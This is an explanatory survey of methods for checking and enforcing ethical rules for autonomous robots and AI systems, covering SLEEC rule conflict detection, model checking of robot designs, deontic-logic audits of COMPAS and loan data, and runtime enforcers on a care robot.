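Traces can be any length, so the solver cannot try them all. Instead, it starts with the events that the formulas require to exist and applies the "for every" statements only to those. The resulting problem is easier to satisfy than the original, so if it has no solution, neither does the original.

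### Turning a proof into a diagnosis

When the solver finds a trace, a simple program can confirm that the trace obeys the rules. When the solver reports that no such trace exists, there is nothing to inspect, and solvers are complicated programs that contain mistakes. Feng, Marsso and Chechik (2024), in *Diagnosis via Proofs of Unsatisfiability for First-Order Logic with Relational Objects*, therefore make the solver record each step of its reasoning, so that a separate procedure can check it. The proof that A is redundant, given B and C, would go roughly like this:

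1. Suppose something breaks A. Then a dressed user asks at some time t, and the curtains do not open by t + 30.
2. By B, the robot signals at t.
3. By C, the curtains open by t + 20.
4. This contradicts step 1.

The checking procedure works backwards from the contradiction and keeps only the steps that lead to it. For one conflict in the rules of the ALMI care robot, this reduced the proof from 664 steps to 137. That is still too long to give to a lawyer, so the program traces the remaining steps back to the words of the rules they came from. The lawyer sees rule A, the phrase "Because of the following SLEEC rules", and rules B and C, with the relevant words highlighted. If A had applied only at night, that condition would not be highlighted, because the proof does not depend on it.

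When the rules are insufficient, the diagnosis is a short trace in which the robot obeys every rule but still causes the harm people feared.

An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist and a doctor used these diagnoses to repair the rules of several systems. For the ALMI conflict, the diagnosis narrowed 39 rules down to two and highlighted seven clauses, of which the group used four. This suggests that people without technical training can use the diagnoses, although no comparison group tried to repair the same rules without them.

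### Conflicts that depend on the situation

Rules A and D clash every time a dressed user asks. Other rules work together for months, then conflict when events happen in a particular order. Feng and colleagues define a *situation* as a complete record of what has happened up to the moment when a rule applies. A situation can also fix some later measures, but not later events, since the robot may still be able to choose those. A rule has a *situational conflict* if there is a situation in which the robot has not yet broken any rule but every possible continuation will break one.

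Their example uses these two rules:

```
when SupportCalled then OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
when OpenCurtainRequest and (not underDressed)
  then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
```

The ban on opening the curtains is rule A with a "not" added. It would be a strange rule for a real robot, but it makes the timing easy to follow. At minute 1 somebody calls support, so the robot must open the curtains by minute 41. At minute 11 the curtains are still closed, and a dressed user asks the robot to open them. The robot now has 40 − (11 − 1) = 30 minutes left to open them, and the ban lasts for exactly those 30 minutes.

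If the request had come at minute 10, the ban would have ended at minute 40, leaving the robot a minute to open the curtains. There would also be no conflict if the robot had opened them before the request. A robot that always acted promptly would never face this conflict, but the rules allow it to wait.

Situational conflicts are harder to find than the other faults. A solver looks for one thing that satisfies some formulas, but here the program must find a situation in which *every* continuation fails. Feng and colleagues use the fact that a SLEEC time limit is always one unbroken interval. They call a duty *active* if it applies and the robot has neither fulfilled nor broken it. An active duty is *forced* if the robot has no other lawful option, such as an `otherwise` clause it could still follow. A duty to do something is *blocked* if a forced ban on doing it lasts at least until the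 duty's deadline. A ban is blocked if a forced duty to do the banned thing has a deadline that falls within the ban. In the example, both rules are forced and each blocks the other.

The program can then run an ordinary satisfiability check for a situation in which the robot has broken no rule so far, but a rule applies and the response it requires is blocked.

### The fallen user and the smoke alarm

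The ALMI robot's rules contain a more realistic conflict. R2 requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. R3 requires a call within four minutes of a fall, but if the user does not assent, it forbids calling for four minutes. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and does not assent, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute s. R2 requires a call between s and s + 2, and R3 forbids one between 0 and 4. The robot cannot obey both if s + 2 ≤ 4, so there is a conflict whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall:

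| Alarm sounds at minute | R2 requires a call by minute | Time left after R3's ban ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | None |
| 1 | 3 | None |
| 2 | 4 | None |
| 3 | 5 | 1 minute |

When Calinescu and colleagues discuss this conflict, they describe the ban as lasting three minutes and the danger period as the three minutes after the fall. But the ban in the rule lasts four minutes, and a three-minute ban would conflict only with an alarm in the first minute.

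They suggest reducing the ban to one minute. Since R2 always allows two minutes, a robot that hears the alarm after the fall can wait for the ban to end and then call. This has a moral drawback, because when there is no fire, the ban now protects a user's refusal of help for only one minute instead of four.

The shorter ban also doesn't help if the events happen in the opposite order. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0. At minute 1½, before the robot has called, the user falls and refuses a call. R2 requires a call by minute 2, but the new ban lasts until minute 2½. This is still a situational conflict by Feng and colleagues' definition. No choice of time limits can remove it, because the user could always fall just before R2's deadline.

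The stakeholders could add an exception that cancels the ban if the alarm is already sounding. They would still need the shorter ban, because a SLEEC rule's conditions are checked only when the rule first applies, so a ban that had already begun would continue if a fire broke out later. Calinescu and colleagues intend the robot's software to give the smoke alarm priority while the robot is running, but their revised rule does not include this.

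R3 also forbids a call for a user who is unconscious and so cannot assent. To find this fault as a case of excessive restriction, somebody has to state the purpose that the rule defeats, for example:

```
exists HumanOnFloor and ((not humanAssents) and (not userResponsive))
  while CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

The fact has to mention both measures because the solver has no information that an unresponsive person cannot assent. R3 forbids calling during these four minutes, so no trace satisfies both the rule and the purpose. If the writer had allowed ten minutes for the call, the rules would have passed the check, because R3 permits a call once the ban ends. The original rules did not include the measure `userResponsive`, so someone had to think of the unconscious user before the solver could confirm the problem.

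Calinescu and colleagues' revised rule keeps the four-minute duty to call, but its exception now includes this measure as well as the shorter ban:

```
unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive)
then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute
```

The robot now has to call for help when the user is unresponsive, and it holds back only when a responsive user does not assent. It could detect responsiveness by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer. If a user did not hear the question and the robot wrongly classified them as unresponsive, it would call for help, which is probably the safer mistake.

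### Checking rules two at a time

Getir Yaman and colleagues look for conflicts by translating each rule into a *process*, a description of which events may happen and in what order. They write the processes in tock-CSP, a language in which the event *tock* marks the passing of one unit of time. The program FDR then runs the processes for two rules side by side with the same measures, and an event they share can happen only when both processes allow it. The rules conflict if the pair can reach a *deadlock*, where nothing more can happen, or a state where only time can pass.

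One of the firefighting drone's rules requires it to fly home within a minute if its battery is critical and the temperature is below 25 degrees. Another forbids it from flying home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. FDR finds a trace in which the battery becomes critical at 20 degrees, 13 seconds pass, the alarm sounds and another 47 seconds pass. The minute is then up, but the drone is still forbidden from flying home. Time cannot continue without breaking the deadline, so the processes are deadlocked.

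Checking rules in pairs keeps each problem small. Rules that have no events in common cannot conflict, so for a dressing robot with 21 rules, only 49 of the 210 possible pairs needed checking. The experts who wrote the rules also liked working on one pair at a time, and thought a large set could be overwhelming to deal with all at once. But some faults involve more than two rules. If rule A is redundant only because of B and C together, a check of pairs would miss it, whereas N-Check analyses the whole set.

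The two methods also interpret the language differently. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' version, a response without a deadline can happen at any time, whereas in Feng and colleagues' version it must happen at once. For example, two rules might both require the drone to sound its alarm when its camera starts near a person, with no deadline in Rule1 and a two-second deadline in Rule2.

FDR reports that Rule1 is redundant, because Rule2 is stricter. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, Rule1 requires an immediate alarm, so Rule2 is the redundant one. Someone who used both programs and deleted every rule that either reported as redundant could lose the warning altogether.

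The process language and Feng and colleagues' definitions can also give different results for conflicts. Suppose the same event makes one rule require the drone to fly home and another require it to sound its alarm. In the process language, a rule can block any event that it mentions in another clause but does not currently require. If each rule mentions the other's response in another clause, neither response can happen. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, the drone could do both.

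Five experts in law, ethics, psychology and engineering tried the pairwise method. They wrote 13 rules for the drone, and the researchers added four. The program found eight conflicts and 22 redundancies. The experts confirmed all of them and ended up with nine rules. The program also found three conflicts and six redundancies in the dressing robot's 21 rules, seven of which the researchers had made up. The robot's conflicts arose mainly because the experts, who at first worked separately, had written the same rule with different names for the robot's capabilities.

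Long deadlines slow the pairwise method down because the measures can change at every tock. Checking the dressing robot's rules took up to 38 minutes on a large server. When the researchers made every deadline four times longer, it took more than five hours. With deadlines eight times longer, the redundancy check on the full set did not finish within its six-hour limit. In Feng and colleagues' solver, a longer deadline only increases a number in an inequality.

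The advantage of tock-CSP is that engineers can use the same translation to check the rules themselves and to check whether a model of the robot obeys them. *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) describes software that does both.

### Nine systems and 233 rules

Feng and colleagues tested N-Check on nine systems. Besides ALMI, the dressing robot and the body-sensor network, these included a drone that looks for diseased trees, a driverless car, a factory robot and a hospital triage system. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules for them, working in small groups. They reviewed the rules by hand before the program saw them, so the faults it found were ones that careful readers had missed or left in place. The rule writers then decided which of the program's reports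 were genuine:

| Fault | Genuine | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Excessive restriction | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

These results add up to 68 genuine faults, although Feng and colleagues report 62 in their summary. Kolyakov and colleagues later reported 40 for the same number of rules. The discrepancies may come from different ways of counting, but neither group explains them.

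Each situational conflict involved two or three rules and depended on the values of two or three of the 20 to 33 measures in the system, which explains why people had not found them by reading. The program took 20 to 46 seconds per system on an ordinary laptop. The rule writers said they would rather have skipped the manual review and used the program from the start, which would have saved them at least ten hours.

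More than half of the genuine faults were cases of insufficiency, which the program could find only because somebody had listed the concerns. All six false alarms came from concerns that the writers had described too generally. Deciding whether a concern was genuine could take a long discussion, for instance about whether it was bad that patients could disconnect the sensors monitoring their health. Of the writers' changes, 60% added a rule, 23% refined an existing rule, 10% deleted one and 7% merged rules. The Normative Requirements Repository's *AutoCar* page prints the driverless car's rules in English and marks in blue the ones the writers corrected after using the program.

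The rule writers all co-authored the study. Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the co-authors who developed the method, but people who want a project to succeed may still be too willing to accept the program's fault reports as genuine. The study also can't show how many faults the program missed, since nobody had an independent list of them.

### Help with repairs

Kolyakov and colleagues improved LEGOS-SLEEC after the rule writers complained that its diagnoses contained too much information. For a conflict in the ALMI rules, the old version showed the values of all 15 measures, but people used only three. The new version shows only the measures that appear in the conflicting rules, which were the three that people used. For an insufficiency, it lists the existing rules that mention the events in question.

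A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor tried both versions, each on different systems. On average, they needed 43% less time to repair a situational conflict with the new version and 52% less for a case of insufficiency. Differences between the four people could account for some of the time saved. The doctor repaired the ALMI conflict faster with the old version than either person who used the new one. The new version also completes words as people type, which saves time regardless of what the diagnosis contains. The list of related rules helped when it had three entries, but with nine it was not much better than reading the whole set of rules.

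FDR's output is harder to read because it is a sequence of events followed by a row of tocks. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* describes a program that passes this output, the rules and a description of the system to a language model. The model explains in English how the conflict arises and suggests two ways to resolve it.

Two small groups of experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology tried it on rule sets with four deliberate faults. Both groups repaired all four faults within the 25 minutes allowed when they had the model's help, but only two without it. Each group used the model first and then worked without it on a different system, so tiredness or a harder system may explain part of the difference. Participants reported that some of the model's suggestions broke the grammar of the SLEEC language.

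An unwise repair is more dangerous than an ungrammatical one because it could still count as a success in the trial, which treated a fault as repaired once the checker stopped reporting it. The model may suggest removing a rule. Deleting R2, for example, would end its conflict with R3, but the robot would no longer have a duty to call for help in a fire. Silva Junior and colleagues interpret a situational conflict in their patient monitor as a trade-off between preventing harm and respecting the patient's autonomy and privacy. On this view, people who repair a conflict are choosing between values, so they need to know what they would lose with each suggested repair.

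### Faults that the checks miss

N-Check deliberately leaves out some situational conflicts, which Feng and colleagues call *transitive*. In these, no current ban blocks the duty, but the robot will have to do something that leads to one. Suppose a care robot has four rules:

- After a fall, it must call support within five minutes.
- After a fall, it must not call support for the first two minutes, so that it can talk to the user.
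- If the user complains of pain, it must begin an examination within two minutes.
- Once it begins an examination, it must not call support for five minutes.

If a user falls and complains of pain at the same moment, the robot cannot obey all four rules. It may not call in the first two minutes. By the end of that time it must have begun the examination, and it then may not call until the deadline has passed. At the moment of the fall, however, only the two-minute ban is in force, so the program counts three minutes in which the robot could still call. The program would report a conflict for the later situation in which the examination has begun. The stakeholders would therefore learn that the rules about calling and examining can conflict, but not that a fall together with a complaint of pain makes the conflict unavoidable.

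The solver also treats events as unrelated unless someone connects them, so Feng and colleagues used GPT-4 to suggest relations such as the one between muting notifications and warning the user. The solver doesn't account for the robot's physical limits either. Two rules that require the robot to call support and fetch a blanket within the same minute count as consistent, even if the robot needs five minutes to reach the cupboard.

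A rule set can pass every check and still be morally wrong. The exceptions in the curtain rule could be swapped, so that the robot exposes a calm, undressed user and refuses a distressed one. The swapped rule would be no more likely than the original to conflict with anything. A robot with no rules passes the tests for conflict, redundancy and excessive restriction. Only the test for insufficiency could detect either problem, and only if someone had listed the harm as a concern.

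Listing the concerns is difficult for the same reason as writing the rules. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) notes that behaviour that people find obviously reasonable in a given situation is very hard to express as a set of requirements. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for every conceivable set of circumstances. In the case of the violent former partner in the garden, the program would report a gap only if someone had already given the robot a measure for a dangerous person outside and listed opening the curtains to that person as a concern.

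## Checking a design against its rules

A robot can break rules even when people have agreed on them and a solver has found them consistent. Engineers can look for such failures before building anything by describing the design as a *state machine*, which lists the system's possible states and the events that move it from one to another. A model checker then searches all paths through the machine for one that breaks a requirement.

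### Model checking on four states

Suppose a simple dressing robot opens the curtains on request but refuses if the user is undressed. If the model leaves out distress, it needs only four states:

| State | If the user undresses or dresses | If the user asks for open curtains |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, dressed (start) | Closed, undressed | Open, dressed |
| Closed, undressed | Closed, dressed | No change, because the robot refuses |
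| Open, dressed | Open, undressed | No change |
| Open, undressed | Open, dressed | No change |

Engineers write the requirements in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time. □p means that p is true now and always afterwards, ◇p means that p is true now or later, and p U q means that q becomes true at some point and p stays true until then. The privacy requirement here is □¬(open ∧ undressed).

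The checker starts in the first state and follows every possible move. It finds a *counterexample*, a path that breaks the requirement: the user asks, the robot opens the curtains, and the user undresses. The robot has obeyed the curtain rule, but the design fails this wider requirement. If the engineers change the model so that the robot closes the curtains whenever the user starts to undress, no path leads to the fourth state and the requirement holds. The proof assumes that the robot always notices in time.

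A requirement such as □(request → ◇answer), which means that every request eventually gets an answer, needs a different kind of counterexample. No finite path can violate it, because the answer might still come. The checker therefore searches for a loop in which the answer never comes, such as a robot retrying a jammed motor forever. A robot that answered after a year would satisfy the requirement, so rules for robots usually include deadlines.

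Larger models soon become unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no measures and a timer that counts 300 seconds give 2¹⁰ × 300 = 307,200 combinations, before the model includes what the robot is doing. Engineers call this growth *state explosion* and limit it by leaving out detail. Getir Yaman and colleagues, for example, have to give each numeric measure a finite range, such as 0 to 35. With that range, the firefighting drone's exception for temperatures above 35 degrees could never apply, and a check would pass without testing it.

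### Agents that choose the least bad plan

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) study systems that sometimes have to choose whether to obey a rule. A software agent makes the decisions using beliefs about the world, goals, and plans for reaching them, while a separate control layer handles continuous movement. According to Charisi and colleagues, the agent's *ethical policy* ranks abstract principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property" from most to least important. Other components label each available plan with the principles it would violate, and the agent picks the least unethical plan under the policy.

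Suppose, for illustration, that an unmanned aircraft has to land at once, and that its policy ranks people first, property second and airspace rules third:

| Landing site | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Busy road | Do not harm people |
| Car park | Do not damage property |
| Closed airfield | Obey airspace rules |

The aircraft breaks the airspace rules and lands on the airfield. If it cannot reach the airfield, it chooses the car park.

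In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) summarise this work as establishing that formal verification can show that an agent selects the most ethical plan available under a given policy. The guarantee covers only the choice among labelled plans. If the route planner never proposes the airfield, or a map component labels the busy road as empty, the aircraft may land on the road even though the theorem is true. The method in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) also depends on labels. It automatically builds a model from obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions, then queries the model in temporal logic.

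One advantage of this approach is that engineers can check the agent's program itself instead of a model of it. Fisher and Dennis introduce a tool for this in *Verifiable Autonomy*, called AJPF, which adapts a model checker for Java programs to agents. Engineers still have to model the agent's surroundings, so a proof covers only what the agent tries to do, given what it believes.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applies the idea to a *consequence engine*, a component that simulates the outcome of each possible action and selects the most ethical one. Earlier engineers had closely integrated the ethical reasoning with the robot's ordinary action selection and tested it by experiment. Rewriting the engine in a programming language for agents makes it possible to verify the selection, but the verification assumes that the simulator's predictions are correct. If the simulator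 wrongly predicts that a person will stop walking, a verified choice can still cause a collision.

A policy that suits one setting may be wrong in another. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) attach a *guard formula* to each part of the rules or model that depends on context. When the formula becomes true, the reasoner updates that part. They combine the HERA library with a model checker for agents so engineers can verify that the system respects the stakeholders' key values in every context. The smart home that refused to turn on the lights in a night fire could have a fire context in which using electricity no longer counts as bad. The verification covers only the contexts that someone has written, and it assumes the guards detect each change of context. If a broken smoke alarm never signals a fire, the home stays in its everyday context.

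Researchers can also check what a machine *ought* to do, as distinct from what it will do. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) formalises and verifies obligations for autonomous vehicles. *Dominance act utilitarianism* is one logic of agency suited to this, and it gives a value to each possible future. An action is optimal if no alternative does at least as well in every case, whatever other road users do, and better in at least one. The car ought to bring about whatever all its optimal actions guarantee. If the designers put too much value on arriving early, the checker could correctly report a duty to overtake that most people would reject.

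### Testing robot models against SLEEC rules

Getir Yaman and colleagues check designs written in RoboChart, a diagram language in which engineers draw robot software as state machines with time limits. A tool translates each diagram into tock-CSP, the process language the team also uses for SLEEC rules. The standard test in such a language is *refinement*. A design refines a specification if every trace of the design is also a trace of the specification.

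This works for events but not for measures. The process for a rule reads a measure at a particular point, such as just after the trigger. A sensible design might read it earlier, more often or in a different order, and would fail an ordinary refinement check for that alone. Calinescu and colleagues add that a rule about high temperatures need not require a temperature-reading mechanism if the system can get the information another way.

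Getir Yaman and colleagues therefore define a looser test. A design conforms to a rule if, for every trace of the design, the rule's process has a trace that meets two conditions:

- The events that the rule mentions are the same in both traces, in the same order and at permitted times.
- At each of those events, the measures that the rule uses have the same values in both traces.

The design may do other things and take other readings in between.

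Their firefighting drone design failed the rule against flying home within five minutes of sounding its alarm. In the counterexample, the drone starts its camera, finds a person nearby and sounds the alarm. One time unit later its battery becomes critical, and it flies home. The experts' revised rule set applied the ban only when the battery was charged, and the same design passed. The change is sensible, since a drone with an empty battery cannot stay in the air, but it means a design can pass because someone weakened the rule.

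### How finishing a task delayed an emergency call

Calinescu and colleagues give an example from the ALMI care robot. Rule R3 requires a call to emergency support within four minutes of a fall if the user assents. In one candidate design, the engineers had inadvertently let the robot finish its current task before it switched to an emergency. The checker returned a trace in which the robot reminds the user about a meal, begins to fetch the ingredients, and then detects a fall:

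| Minutes since the fall | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot detects the user on the floor |
| 3 | It abandons the ingredients |
| 5 | It registers that the user assents, and calls support |

The call comes a minute late. A tester could easily miss this fault, because it depends on what the robot was doing when the user fell and on how the user answered. If the user had not assented, R3 would have banned the call for the first four minutes, and the slow robot would have broken no rule.

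The trace shows two delays that the engineers could shorten. If the robot dropped the ingredients at once and everything else took as long as before, it would call after two minutes. The remaining delay also matters because, under R3, whether the robot must call or must not call depends on the user's assent at the moment of the fall. In this trace, the robot registers the answer five minutes later.

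### What conformance leaves out

A robot that conforms to a rule obeys it in every behaviour of the model, but the engineers check only the rules whose events the model contains. For the drone, these were two of the nine rules left after the experts removed conflicts and redundancies, and for the dressing robot, five of 16. Getir Yaman and colleagues leave out the others because a rule whose trigger never occurs cannot apply, and a rule whose response the robot lacks can never be satisfied once triggered. Leaving out the second kind of rule can hide a serious fault. For example, the engineers would not test a robot that cannot call for help against the rule that requires a call, so someone has to ask separately whether the robot should have that ability.

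The dressing robot failed one of its five rules. Its design allowed one minute to call support after a fall. The rule gave the robot two minutes after an abandoned dressing to get the user's agreement to try again, and blocked the call during that time. If a fall and an abandoned dressing happened together, the robot could not meet the one-minute deadline. A domain expert judged that limit too strict, so the remedy was to relax it.

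The experts made that decision without the checker, and it is debatable. They could instead have let a fall cancel the wait over the clothes. The printed rule on falls also requires a call within one minute when the user assents and there is no emergency, so a longer deadline could break that rule instead.

The same robot shows how a written description can differ from the model. Getir Yaman and colleagues write that the robot opens the curtains if the user is neither underdressed nor highly distressed, and otherwise refuses. A robot built that way would refuse an undressed, highly distressed user, even though the curtain rule requires it to open them. Yet the checker confirmed that the design obeys the rule, so the sentence probably misdescribes the diagram. If so, a carer who approved the design based on that sentence would have approved a different robot from the one that passed the check.

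### Fairness and explainability over time

In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya T.V. and Rao (2025) apply logic to systems that classify people. They combine the temporal operators with those of standard deontic logic, so that □O¬p, for example, means that p is forbidden now and at every later time. Their axioms include the following, with the predicates spelled out:

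- Ethical → □Fair: an ethical system is fair now and always.
- ¬Fair → Biased, and Biased → ¬Ethical.
- Ethical → Transparent: people can understand an ethical system's decisions.
- Retrofitted → Ethical: a system is ethical if an external program explains its decisions.

They prove ◇¬Fair → ◇¬Ethical from the second line, so a system that ever becomes unfair will be unethical at that time. The proof is correct, but some of the axioms are hard to believe. The first and last axioms together imply Retrofitted → □Fair, which would mean that a lender could make a biased system permanently fair by attaching an explanation program to it.

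Another axiom states that any system that learns iteratively will at some point be free of bias, both in training and in use. Priya T.V. and Rao derive from it that a system biased in training will eventually lose its bias in use. Their conclusion repeats the assumption and gives no reason to expect that retraining a particular model will help.

They then used the solver Z3 to check two sets of records against five properties each. One set came from COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, and the other from a loan prediction system. COMPAS failed two properties about sensitive attributes such as race and one about labelling people with no prior offences. The loan system failed one property about treating similar applicants alike and one about sensitive attributes.

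The formulas do not support such a simple reading. In the ban on basing COMPAS labels on sensitive attributes, η means that the system considers a person's sensitive attributes and σ means that it labels the person a recidivist:

¬P(η → σ)

Forbidding η → σ means requiring its negation, η ∧ ¬σ, so the formula is equivalent to O(η ∧ ¬σ). It requires COMPAS to consider every defendant's sensitive attributes and not to label any defendant a recidivist. Forbidding η ∧ σ would be closer to the English wording. The loan formula has the same structure, so it requires the system to consider every applicant's sensitive attributes and to reject every applicant.

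Linking the symbols to data adds another problem. The records do not show what either system considered, so Priya T.V. and Rao make η true of African-American defendants in one dataset and of women in the other. They also treat "the system assesses this person" as true when the data record that the person reoffended. In their Z3 encoding, the requirement to assess people without using sensitive attributes then becomes the claim that everyone who is not African-American reoffended. Any realistic dataset would fail this test, however fair the scores were.

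Some of the passes are no more informative. The loan system satisfies a duty to give each applicant a decision because the formula requires only that the system either approve the application or not, which is always true. It satisfies the duty to allow appeals because the encoding treats "may appeal" as meaning "was rejected".

The test of similar applicants requires the same decision for any two people whose credit scores and incomes are close, so its failure means that the records contain at least one such pair with different decisions. Priya T.V. and Rao interpret this as a disparity between men and women, but the formula does not include gender, so two men with different debts could also cause the failure.

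These checks are not evidence that COMPAS is unfair, though it may well be. Priya T.V. and Rao limit their results to recorded decisions in example datasets, and make no claim about the models' weights, their training or the deployed systems. Even with better formulas, records alone could not show whether someone would have received a different decision if their race had been different, because they contain only the decision that person actually received.

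Requirements about handling data probably suit this kind of logic better, since a program can log each step. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) takes its requirements for a study of mental health and financial data from an ethics review, a data-protection assessment and the literature. It compiles obligations and prohibitions that apply over time into constraints for the study.

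### Formal raising: a program and a proposal

Drechsler and Plump want ethical properties to shape a model throughout its development. They build on "model raising", a recent proposal by Aydin and colleagues to teach language models values from the start of training instead of adding them afterwards. Their version, *formal raising*, would add explicit properties that a program can check.

The implementation so far is a short program in C that compares possible actions. Each property has a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. The program starts at the highest priority and counts how many properties each action violates at that level. It chooses the action with fewer violations, or moves down a level if the counts are equal. If an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth endangers a life and lying does not, so the program chooses the lie.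 This requires no exception to the rule against lying, and the program can still report that the lie violates truthfulness. If two actions tie at every level, it reports that the properties give no basis for choosing between them.

The program counts how many properties an action violates, regardless of how many people are affected. Suppose one action endangers a single person and reveals a secret, while another endangers a thousand people and keeps the secret. Both violate the protection of life once, so if they are otherwise equal, the program ranks endangering the thousand as better because it protects privacy.

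Drechsler and Plump also allow *hard* properties, which take precedence over all the others. In their example, non-discrimination is a hard property but protection of life is not, so if the only way to save someone involves discrimination, the program ranks letting the person die above saving them. Some people might accept that result, but it is easy to miss in a table that gives life a priority of 100 and non-discrimination a priority of 80.

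The paper proves no theorem about the program and trains no model. Its other parts are proposals, including properties that extend over time and a training process that would use the program's verdicts as examples or feedback. A model trained on correct verdicts could still act against them, and Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that preserving the strict meaning of hard properties during learning is difficult.

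Their sketches for properties over time borrow from PSL, a language that engineers use to specify hardware. One is meant to require assistance at some point in the two steps after the system detects a threat to life:

```
always (life_threat_detected -> next_a[1..2](assistance))
```

In PSL, `next_a` requires the condition at *every* step in the range, and `next_e` requires it at *some* step. As written, the formula rejects a system that helps immediately and has finished by the second step. Drechsler and Plump note that the exact encoding depends on the version of PSL. The mistake is easy to correct, but a checker would apply the incorrect formula until someone noticed.

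### From the model to the machine

Engineers can translate a verified RoboChart model into code automatically, which avoids the mistakes of rewriting it by hand. The verified properties also hold for the robot if the translator preserves the model's behaviour and the hardware meets the model's assumptions. In the dressing robot's model, calling support is an operation that the robot's platform provides and that must finish within 60 seconds, including dialling. The proof takes this deadline as given, so it would still hold for the model if a busy line made the real robot miss the deadline.

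Models also simplify time. A model with one tick a minute has far fewer states than a model with one tick a second, but its deadlines are less exact. If a user falls one second after a tick and the robot calls one second before the fifth tick after the fall, only four ticks separate the two events. The call would count as meeting a four-minute limit, although it came 4 minutes and 58 seconds after the fall.

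The size of the model largely determines how long a check takes. On a server with two terabytes of memory, the small drone model took 14 seconds to check and the dressing robot model about 14 minutes. Getir Yaman and colleagues consider this acceptable for work done before deployment, but they warn that larger models may be too large to check, partly because their checker, FDR, is not optimised for models that include time. They see a promising alternative in theorem proving, which does not have to visit every state.

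Proofs can also go out of date when engineers change the design. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to update them in *assurance cases*, the structured arguments that many safety standards require. Engineers write each requirement in a fixed template, and a program turns it into a formula, sends it to a suitable checker and attaches the result to the argument. The program can repeat the checks automatically when the design changes, but a person has to rewrite any requirements that change. The case studies include a mail delivery robot and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle.

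This method was developed for safety, but engineers could also apply it to ethical requirements written in the same form. The proofs would still support only the lowest level of the argument. One example that Yan and colleagues reproduce rests on the explicit assumption that engineers have identified all the hazards, which no model checker can confirm. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* describes a related step, in which engineers have to refine requirements on a system's behaviour in its environment into requirements on what the system itself does. For example, whether a fallen user gets help also depends on the ambulance service, so the robot's model can include only the requirement that the robot calls within four minutes.

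A learned system has no ready-made model to check. Its weights determine how inputs become outputs, but they do not name states such as "the user has fallen" or list the transitions between them. Before a checker can test a rule about falls, someone has to find or construct those states and describe how the surroundings respond to the system's actions. Drechsler and Plump call it unrealistic to verify arbitrary internals of a language model with current techniques. They suggest specifying the parts around it that have definite states, such as its tool calls and memory operations, and connecting guarantees about those parts to the statistical component.

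Another option is to build a simpler model from the learned behaviour. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give one algorithm that checks whether a learning agent has the right obligations and another that changes its policy to meet them. They demonstrate the two algorithms on small grid worlds and on abstractions of neural decision policies. They describe these abstractions as accurate, and the guarantee for the original network depends on that accuracy. If engineers train the network further, they must rebuild and recheck the abstraction.

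## Enforcing rules while a system runs

Where checks before deployment fall short, engineers can add an *enforcer*, a program that checks the system's decisions as it makes them. In its simplest form, an enforcer repeats five steps:

1. It observes the surroundings through the system's sensors.
2. It updates its list of facts, such as "the user is undressed".
3. It derives the duties that apply, given those facts.
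4. It compares the duties with the action the system is about to take.
5. It allows the action, blocks it or replaces it with another.

Suppose a calm, undressed user asks the dressing robot to open the curtains, and the robot's planner proposes to do so. The enforcer would stop the curtain motor and make the robot explain why. Because the enforcer needs only the current facts, it avoids the state explosion that occurs in model checking. For the same reason, it cannot detect when a harmless action will make a later violation unavoidable.

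### A care robot in a rehabilitation centre

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes SLEEC@run.time, a system that enforces nine SLEEC rules on a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes exercise and follow their diets. A *monitor* turns readings from the robot and the patient's smart watch into the conditions used in the rules. An *enforcer* sends these conditions to a server, which runs the rules as an abstract state machine (a program whose steps have an exact mathematical definition) and returns the duties that currently apply. An *executor* translates each duty into tasks for the robot.

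The enforcer does not inspect each action that the robot proposes. When a rule applies, it sends the robot a task, which overrides whatever the robot had planned. One rule covers a patient who stops exercising. By default, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. It has three exceptions, for too few repetitions, for a patient whom the robot has already encouraged, and for physical problems caused by the exercise. The exceptions are nested, as in the curtain rule, which gives these results:

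| Patient who has stopped exercising | Task for the robot |
|---|---|
| Finished the repetitions | Show the next exercise |
| Too few repetitions | Encourage the patient |
| Too few, already encouraged | Ask on the screen how to continue |
| Too few, already encouraged, in pain | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |
| Too few, not yet encouraged, in pain | Encourage the patient |
| Finished the repetitions, in pain | Show the next exercise |

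The researchers chose this order so that the robot would not interrupt a session when a patient merely lacked motivation. They say the robot's ordinary software, outside the SLEEC rules, should handle severe physical problems. But the enforcer's tasks override the robot's own plans, so an instruction to show the next exercise could displace a plan to fetch help.

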